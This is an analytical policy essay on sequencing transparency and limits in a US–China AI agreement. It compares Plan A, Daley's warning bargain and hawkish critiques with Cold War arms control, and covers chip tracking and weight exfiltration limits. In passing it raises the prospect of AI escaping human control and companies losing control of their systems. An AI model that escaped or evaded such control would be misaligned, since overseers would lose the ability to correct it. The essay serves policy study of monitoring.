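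The report deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions: that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that work. It suggests that one scheme could work under all four. The scheme combines special monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that can check another country's records without revealing them. The report therefore recommends that governments invest in verification early, because the results determine which limits they can later agree on.

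IFP, a US think tank, has recommended using the new dialogue for this purpose. It wants the two governments to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

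### Limits first, with whatever checks exist

The opposite argument is that a crisis will come before the tools are ready. Treaties take years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three to negotiate and two more to come into force. A president who became convinced that AI was about to escape human control might have only days to act, as Kennedy did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and would have to rely on spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. On this view, the two countries should first make a crude interim deal that slows the most dangerous work, then use the extra time to build something better. Fewer than 100 people now work full time on monitoring frontier AI, and an interim deal would bring in far more people and money, so the more elaborate tools can wait.

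The Cuban crisis gives this argument some support. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American aircraft and ships watched the missiles leave. The hot line and the test ban followed within a year, both without inspectors. But missiles on a ship's deck are easy to photograph, whereas a data centre that switches from training a new model to answering customers' questions may look much the same from outside. An interim deal on AI would therefore probably need people or devices inside the building from the start.

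The agreements of 1963 and 1972 also suggest that crude limits last longer than their negotiators intend, and that competition moves to whatever the limits leave out. It moved to underground tests after the 1963 agreement and to multiple warheads after the 1972 one. An interim cap on the size of training runs would give companies more reason to look for better algorithms, which are much harder to monitor.

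A government could also limit itself without any deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. He reasons that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. One of his suggested rules would reserve 80 per cent of a company's computing power for serving customers and leave 20 per cent for research. Acting first and inviting the other side to follow resembles Khrushchev's policy of "mutual example". It requires no foreign inspection, but either side can quietly reverse course, as Khrushchev did with his troop cuts in 1961.

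### Both together: Plan A

Kokotajlo's group had published a much more ambitious scheme in July 2026. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Kokotajlo and three co-authors describe a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They call the scheme Plan A and present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. They designed it to work even if each government expects the other to cheat.

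Three accounts of the plan fill in the order of measures. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the opening, *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers the control of chips, and the group's own *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains what each side would see. Together they give roughly this sequence:

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and both stop training new models. The stop lasts about six months.
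2. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with auditors in the factories.
3. They trace the existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres. The group estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent.
4. They move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect.
5. They let companies train new models up to a shared ceiling on capabilities, and raise it for both countries at the same rate.

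In Plan A, the first limit is a ban on all large training runs, which takes effect with the first disclosure and well before detailed inspection. Declarations and site visits are enough to verify the ban, because any large run is a violation. A ceiling needs much more, since auditors have to see what each run is for and how capable the result is. The designers of the INF Treaty likewise relied on a total ban being easier to verify when they banned a whole class of missiles. The ceiling replaces the ban once the auditors have their equipment, which should take a year or two according to *Introducing Plan A*.

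The plan also deals with chips that go undetected. Suppose each country has a million advanced chips and one country hides 1.5 per cent of its stock, or 15,000. While lawful training continues on the rest, the hidden chips add little. If a treaty permanently stops all training, those 15,000 are the only chips still training a new model. Hidden missiles posed the same problem under the Soviet draft of 1962, and the Gromyko umbrella would have eased it. The group calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The risk from hidden chips is one reason the group wants lawful research to resume, and *A short summary* lists it among the drawbacks of a permanent halt.

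Plan A calls for far more transparency than verification requires. Under its preferred version, called total research transparency, companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, and withhold mainly the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The group argues mainly that outside experts could then correct bad decisions by governments and companies, and that abusing power in secret would be hard. Publication would also help verification, because thousands of people would read the records instead of a few auditors.

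Publishing algorithms creates a problem that the inspectors of the 1960s never had to consider, because it helps whoever owns hidden chips. Telling the Americans how many missiles the Soviet Union had would not have made a hidden missile any better. The group estimates very roughly that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent if auditors released only edited reports, and 14 per cent if researchers lived inside a sealed site. It accepts the highest figure because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. A government that feared secret projects more would have reason to choose one of the narrower versions, both of which would still let in the other side's auditors.

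Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that a shared danger settles the bargaining. In his view, the two governments would still have to agree on who sets the ceilings and who inspects sites with military links, and each would ask which side gains more. Khrushchev raised a question similar to the one about inspection with McCloy, over access to missile sites.

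Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement that also combines transparency with limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training until development is safe. The agreement includes verification because the parties do not trust each other.

| Proposal | Order | Main reason |
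|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | Transparency first: joint work on checkable claims, then stronger measures if needed | Countries keep promises more readily when they can see others keeping them |
| Harack and colleagues | Transparency first: verification tools, then rules on computation | Nobody can yet check such rules |
| Interim deal in a crisis | Limits first, with coarse monitoring | There may be no time to build the tools |
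| Kokotajlo's domestic rules | Limits first, by example | Slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones |
| *AI 2040* | Both together: declarations and a pause, then audits and a ceiling | Each side expects the other to cheat |
| Scher and colleagues | Both together, in one agreement | The parties do not trust each other |

### The Baruch Plan as a precedent

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, is the best-known use of the Baruch Plan in AI policy. It concludes that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people fear a technology, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. American records from August 1946 support this, since they show that Baruch's own delegation had not decided whether the United States would destroy its bombs.

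Plan A resembles the 1946 scheme in what it would control first. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted to control uranium first because nobody could make a bomb without it. Plan A begins with chips for the same reason, and chips are in some ways easier to control. Uranium lay in the ground in many countries, but according to *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them.

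Plan A also separates data centres much as the consultants separated dangerous plants from harmless ones. Companies may train models only in designated research data centres, and ordinary data centres may only run approved models, so an undeclared training run would be a violation in itself.

The two schemes differ over ownership. Under Plan A, companies keep their data centres and the two governments audit them, which is closer to Gromyko's inspection plan of 1947 than to Baruch's Authority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses another common model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also inspects plants it does not own. A writer who cites both the Baruch Plan and the agency as models for AI is therefore citing two conflicting approaches to ownership.

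In 1946 the Soviet Union had objections beyond the timing of inspection and was already building a bomb, so the history gives little support to the claim that the great powers missed an agreement because the United States demanded inspection too early. It also gives little support to the claim that states will never accept control over a powerful technology, because no government tested a smaller bargain in those years, and later treaties succeeded by requiring less.

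Baruch's plan set no date for the United States to give up its bombs and did not say who would decide when controls were adequate. The same objection applies to a proposal under which a rival would disclose its chips now in return for limits at some later stage.

### What governments could count

SALT worked because missile silos were large, fixed and slow to build. The case for early limits on AI depends on how much of AI shares these traits. This table compares the main things an agreement might cover with their closest Cold War counterparts.

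| AI fact | Closest counterpart | How far the likeness holds |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Missile silos | Well: they are big, fixed and use a great deal of power |
| New chips | Missiles leaving a factory | Well, while few factories make them |
| Chips already sold | Missiles in warehouses | Partly: sales records help, but owners can move chips |
| What a data centre computes | Warheads under a nose cone | Partly: a check needs cooperation from the owner |
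| Model weights | Hidden bombs | Poorly: a thief can copy them and leave the original in place |
| Algorithms | A weapon designer's knowledge | Poorly: a researcher can carry them in her head |
| Small runs spread over many sites | Hidden mobile missiles | Fairly: each site may be too small to notice |

Even though chips can be counted, inspectors might miss some of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Nobody has established the smallest site they could find, and researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. A government with 100,000 hidden H100s could put 5,000 in each of 20 buildings, each half the size at which anyone has shown that detection works. The Oxford authors assumed that developers could train a large model across such sites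 with little loss of efficiency.

Chip tracking can begin before there is a treaty. The United States already limits which chips China may buy, and it tightened those rules, which also cover Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad, in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods for checking where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, which could be ready in about a year. They think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Beijing might disagree, since Washington would be learning where China's chips are through a system it built to keep chips from China.

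Model weights are the clearest case of a hidden stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make copying them somewhat easier to detect. This is a weak safeguard, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Plan A would cap the data leaving its research centres at about one megabyte a second, but a one-terabyte model using the whole connection would still get out in less than 12 days. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how large the models are and on somebody spotting disguised weights in the public log of all outgoing data.

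Limits on research are even harder to verify, because they concern what people know and try. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check them and acknowledges that such work could also help people evade the limits.

Jules Moch argued in 1959 that hidden bombs are worthless without carriers. Weights and algorithms likewise do nothing without chips to run them, so a state could avoid some of these problems by limiting chips and leaving weights and algorithms uncounted. This argument is sound for now but gets weaker every year. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and *Introducing Plan A* warns that work which now needs a data centre the size of a city may later need only a university's computers. Rockets did not shrink like this between 1959 and 1962. An agreement that counts chips therefore has to come early, or lower its threshold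 as algorithms improve.

AI agreements may also be able to use verification methods that Cold War inspectors did not have. Lawfare describes computing methods that let one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another state, which sees only the result. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. If McCloy could have confirmed that the Soviet Union had no more than 70 missiles without learning where they were, much of Khrushchev's objection would have disappeared.

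Such a proof covers only the computers that a state connects to the system. It could show that a declared data centre had obeyed a limit on training, but someone would still have to search undeclared sites for the other 15,000 chips.

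## Which order AI leaders and laggards would prefer

When the United States first asked for inspection before disarmament, in 1946, it was ahead of the Soviet Union in atomic weapons and also had the more open society. Either difference could explain why the two governments wanted opposite orders, so it isn't safe to assume that the country leading in AI will want inspection first and the one trailing will want limits first. The United States leads China in AI, but its top companies guard their methods closely, so its position differs from the one it held in 1946.

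### Being ahead and being open

A state loses more from a limit the further ahead it is, but how much it loses from inspection depends on what it has to hide. In a few earlier cases, a government's attitude to inspection seems to have depended more on its secrets in that particular field than on whether it was ahead or how free its society was. Moscow refused an early count of armies although its own was thought to be the larger. Washington put its atomic weapons last in the 1952 arms census, and Britain opposed inspectors in the early 1930s despite its free press.

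The table shows the order each kind of state would prefer, on these assumptions:

- The limit stops both countries at the same level.
- Each country expects the other to cheat if it can.
- Any right to inspect is mutual.
- Neither country can see enough from outside to do without cooperation.

"Much to hide" means that inspectors would learn things a rival could use, beyond whether the state was complying.

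| | Little to hide | Much to hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Ahead** | Verification first: a limit costs it its lead, so it wants proof, and inspection costs it little | No broad agreement: it wants proof but does not want to give the same access in return, so it prefers to watch and restrain its rival by its own means |
| **Behind** | Limits first, with inspection as soon as the leader asks: stopping the leader is worth more to it than secrecy | Limits first, with inspection late |

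The Soviet Union of 1946 belongs in the bottom right corner. The United States was usually near the top left, but it was further right on atomic secrets.

The bottom row depends heavily on the first assumption, because some limits would leave a laggard behind permanently. The next table assumes that one country is eight months behind and that both would otherwise progress at the same speed.

| Limit | Effect on the eight-month gap | Who has reason to object |
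|---|---|---|
| Each country stops where it is | It becomes permanent | The laggard |
| Both stop at the leader's present level | It closes after 8 months | The leader |
| Both stop at a level the leader will reach in 4 months | It closes after 12 months | The leader |
| Both continue at half speed | The laggard needs 16 months to reach the leader's present level | The laggard |
| Only the leader stops | It closes after 8 months and then reverses | The leader |

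A laggard might therefore demand a common ceiling and reject a freeze, although both are limits. Under a freeze, a laggard that secretly kept training would catch up in eight months, which gives the leader a strong reason to want verification first. But if inspectors learned methods worth three months of progress, the leader would lose part of its lead even to a rival that kept the agreement.

### How far China is behind

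The published estimates look inconsistent. In April 2026 an American government testing centre evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the American lead and beat models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks.

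In the autumn, the state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A model can be excellent at building web pages but mediocre at finding security holes. A 3 per cent gap on a test can also amount to an eight-month gap if the best scores rise by a little under 0.4 per cent a month. CAISI compared publicly released models, so its estimate leaves out whatever companies in either country are holding back. China seems to be less than a year behind overall and very little behind on some tasks. The gap was wider in 1946, when the Soviet Union was three years from its first bomb test.

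The gap in chips will probably last longer. Anthropic described the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it gains commercially if Washington accepts this view. But Ahmed also listed export controls and China's still-maturing chips among the reasons its models might slip.

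A gap in the number of chips two countries hold affects which limits each could accept. If one country had three times as many chips as the other, capping both at the lower total would require cuts only from the country with more, while a freeze would preserve the three-to-one ratio.

None of these figures shows what would happen if American companies slowed down. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) treat that as the more important question. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built with China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

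If half of China's progress came from American sources and that half ended when American companies stopped, China would need 16 months to close an eight-month gap. In practice it would probably need less, because Chinese companies could keep distilling existing American models. Distillation would help them catch up much more than it would help them pull ahead.

### What each country has to hide

Although American society is more open than Chinese society, American AI is in some ways more closed. The leading American companies keep their model weights secret. Several Chinese companies release theirs for anyone to download, so a foreign inspector would learn nothing new from seeing those weights. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) puts their total downloads at more than 10 billion. The state newspaper also quotes Clément Delangue, head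 of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contrasting China's culture of sharing with American companies that are "building in silos".

Published weights do not show which chips a company used or where its training data came from, and Chinese companies may have more to hide on both points. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation campaigns. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

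An inspector checking the size of a training run in a Chinese company's records might also find text generated by an American model, or chips that American rules barred the company from buying. The US government could use this evidence to justify new sanctions. Chinese officials therefore have reason to fear that inspections would expose their companies to export controls, a fear comparable to that of Soviet officials, who worried that inspectors would find targets for bombers.

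The two countries therefore occupy different places in the first table depending on the subject.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Ahead, with less to hide | Behind, with more to hide |
| Training methods and model weights | Ahead, with much to hide | Behind, with less to hide |

The Cold War alignment repeats for chips, where Washington would probably want declarations before limits and Beijing would probably resist them. The United States has more to lose from disclosing methods, so the alignment does not hold there. Under a plan such as *AI 2040*, in which companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, the American side would have to give up more. This comparison is rough, because both countries also have secret military projects that neither would want to show.

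### Daley on warning

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a more modest agreement than a limit on capability. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. Both could keep building more capable systems, but neither could surprise the other with one.

Whether the leader would join depends on how long it expects its lead to last. If the lead is small and temporary, both countries gain from warning, since neither has to prepare for the worst. But if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, warning weakens that advantage. The laggard may welcome this, but Daley sees no reason for the leader to take part.

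One can put this as a simple comparison. Let W be the value to the leader of being warned about its rival, G the value of a lasting monopoly, and q the amount by which secrecy raises its chance of getting one. The leader should join only if

W > q × G

If W is 10 and G is 200, the leader should refuse warning once secrecy adds more than five percentage points to its chance of a monopoly. A government that places an enormous value on a monopoly can therefore refuse warning even if it thinks one is unlikely.

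Some American leaders do describe the prize in these terms. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A lead of eight months could become decisive if that process compounds, but Daley's bargain is more attractive to Washington if Chinese companies can keep closing such gaps.

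Apart from this bargain, fear of losing control of AI may also give a leader a reason to join. Amodei mainly worries that companies will lose control of their own systems, and he wants time to prevent it. A government that shared this fear might accept monitoring to get a slowdown, even if it expected to win the race.

Daley also claims that better monitoring can make agreement harder. The software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to infer other facts from the data a country supplies to show compliance. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and breakdown records might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures and data on power consumption and hiring, and could also store them to analyse years later with better AI.

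The totals declared for each zone under the American plan of 1962 carried a similar risk. Cryptographic proofs would help, but Daley points out that a proof can limit only what its own record reveals.

He describes a loop that draws on Coe and Vaynman's model and Gallagher's work on verification:

1. A government fears espionage, so it restricts what monitors may see.
2. The restriction leaves its rival less certain that it is complying.
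3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks reveal more, and the fear of espionage grows.

The loop is plausible but not inevitable, since the missile sensor built for the INF Treaty made inspection easier to accept because it revealed less. Daley wants the same for AI, and calls it "filterability". Monitors would receive only the information that shows compliance, and the inspected country could check what they had collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can be done against a determined state.

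### Does Beijing want limits in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give a simpler account of what a laggard wants. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research institute, they argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

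They also expect China to cheat. American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. They consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent rather than negotiate.

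Their evidence that Beijing wants limits is thin. They rely largely on the Global AI Governance Action Plan that China published in July 2025 and on China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. They themselves describe the Chinese proposals as concerning cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, in a section they disclose was largely written by an AI model. Sharing technology would help a laggard catch up, but it would not limit anyone.

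Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors could hardly check every use of a general-purpose model. Training is easier to monitor because a large run needs many chips and a great deal of power, and Daley thinks monitoring it is reasonable for now. Denying chips to a rival also requires monitoring, because a government cannot stop leaks without finding out where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg themselves report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

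Someone who expects China to cheat can still favour an agreement with strict checks. Beall (2025) told a US House committee that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that "maybe there could be a deal" on superintelligence if verification worked. This is a conventional verification-first position. Dodge and Hochberg reject it because they think no verification would be good enough, which puts them close to the top right corner of the first table.

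Chinese officials and scholars made the opposing case in September, mostly in response to Amodei. He had called for a slowdown while also demanding that Washington keep advanced chips from China. China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier computing power.

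Lee's question is harder to answer than the ministry's accusation. A country under chip controls already faces a one-sided limit and would gain very little from a treaty that added inspection without lifting the controls. But the Chinese replies do not address the American worry about cheating. They accuse Washington of bad motives in return, without explaining how outsiders could check that Chinese companies were keeping a promise.

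Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more constructive, telling Lim and Kok that the proposed incident channel required only an acknowledgement that both countries were vulnerable, not strategic trust.

Kanchwala (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, that Chinese AI experts wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures. This counts against the theory that a laggard wants everyone to slow down. Their position fits the case in the second table where both countries continue at half speed, which would double the time China needed to reach the present American level. But the experts do not speak for the government, and they may have rejected the proposal because of who made it.

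### What the two governments have asked for

Neither the United States nor China has adopted its Cold War counterpart's position. Washington has shown little interest in accepting a limit, so it has not asked to inspect Chinese data centres first. In September, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead. US chip controls restrain China without requiring any American disclosure, which matches the prediction in the table for a leader with much to hide.

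The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a different reason why a leader might negotiate. He said in May that he did not think the two countries would be holding talks if China were ahead, and that Washington would set out American best practices and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This is compatible with Daley's prediction, though it looks like the reverse, because the dialogue that followed does not oblige American companies to declare any training runs. Washington can therefore negotiate while it is ahead and give up almost none of its lead.

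Beijing calls for global cooperation and says it takes AI safety seriously, but Lim and Kok report that it objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. In 1946 the Soviet Union wanted an immediate ban on atomic bombs, which it did not yet have, whereas China has not asked for a halt to American training. One likely reason is that a halt would also stop China when its companies are close enough to hope to draw level. The Soviet convention would have banned bombs but let Soviet reactors keep running, while a ban on training would leave China no similar way to continue its work.

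Some American advocates of an eventual agreement want the United States to widen its lead first. IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on Noahpinion, argues that a longer lead would give the country more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. With a 20-month lead, for example, American companies could spend a year on safety and still be ahead.

But the leverage may be hard to use. A longer lead makes a freeze less acceptable to China and, by Daley's reasoning, makes warning less attractive to Washington. Washington and Moscow agreed to freeze their launchers only after the American lead had shrunk.

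### Where companies want something different

Governments owned the missiles they discussed in 1962, but private companies own most advanced AI. Several American companies have asked for limits that the US government has not sought. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, independent evaluators would get access to each company much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

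This is roughly verification-first, with inspectors whom the company has accepted and who do not work for a rival state. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the call within a day. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the call.

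These positions match the companies' commercial interests fairly well. A company near the front can slow down without losing customers only if its competitors slow down too, so it benefits from a rule that binds everyone. Nvidia sells chips to all of them and would probably sell fewer under such a rule. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Anthropic wanted restrictions on Chinese companies partly because their cheaper open models threatened its business. That may be true, and the safety argument may still be right, since Amodei also asked for limits on his own company.

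Chinese developers have their own reasons to keep going. In Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, writes on his personal blog that if he stopped working, other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it. Open release suits Beijing for now because it attracts users around the world to Chinese models, but it would complicate a later agreement because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

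Foreign inspection would put companies at odds with their governments more than domestic evaluation does. The US government might agree to show Chinese inspectors some training records in exchange for seeing China's. The company that owned the records would bear much of the risk, since its methods could reach competitors at home as well as in China. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the proposed incident channel, and that companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.
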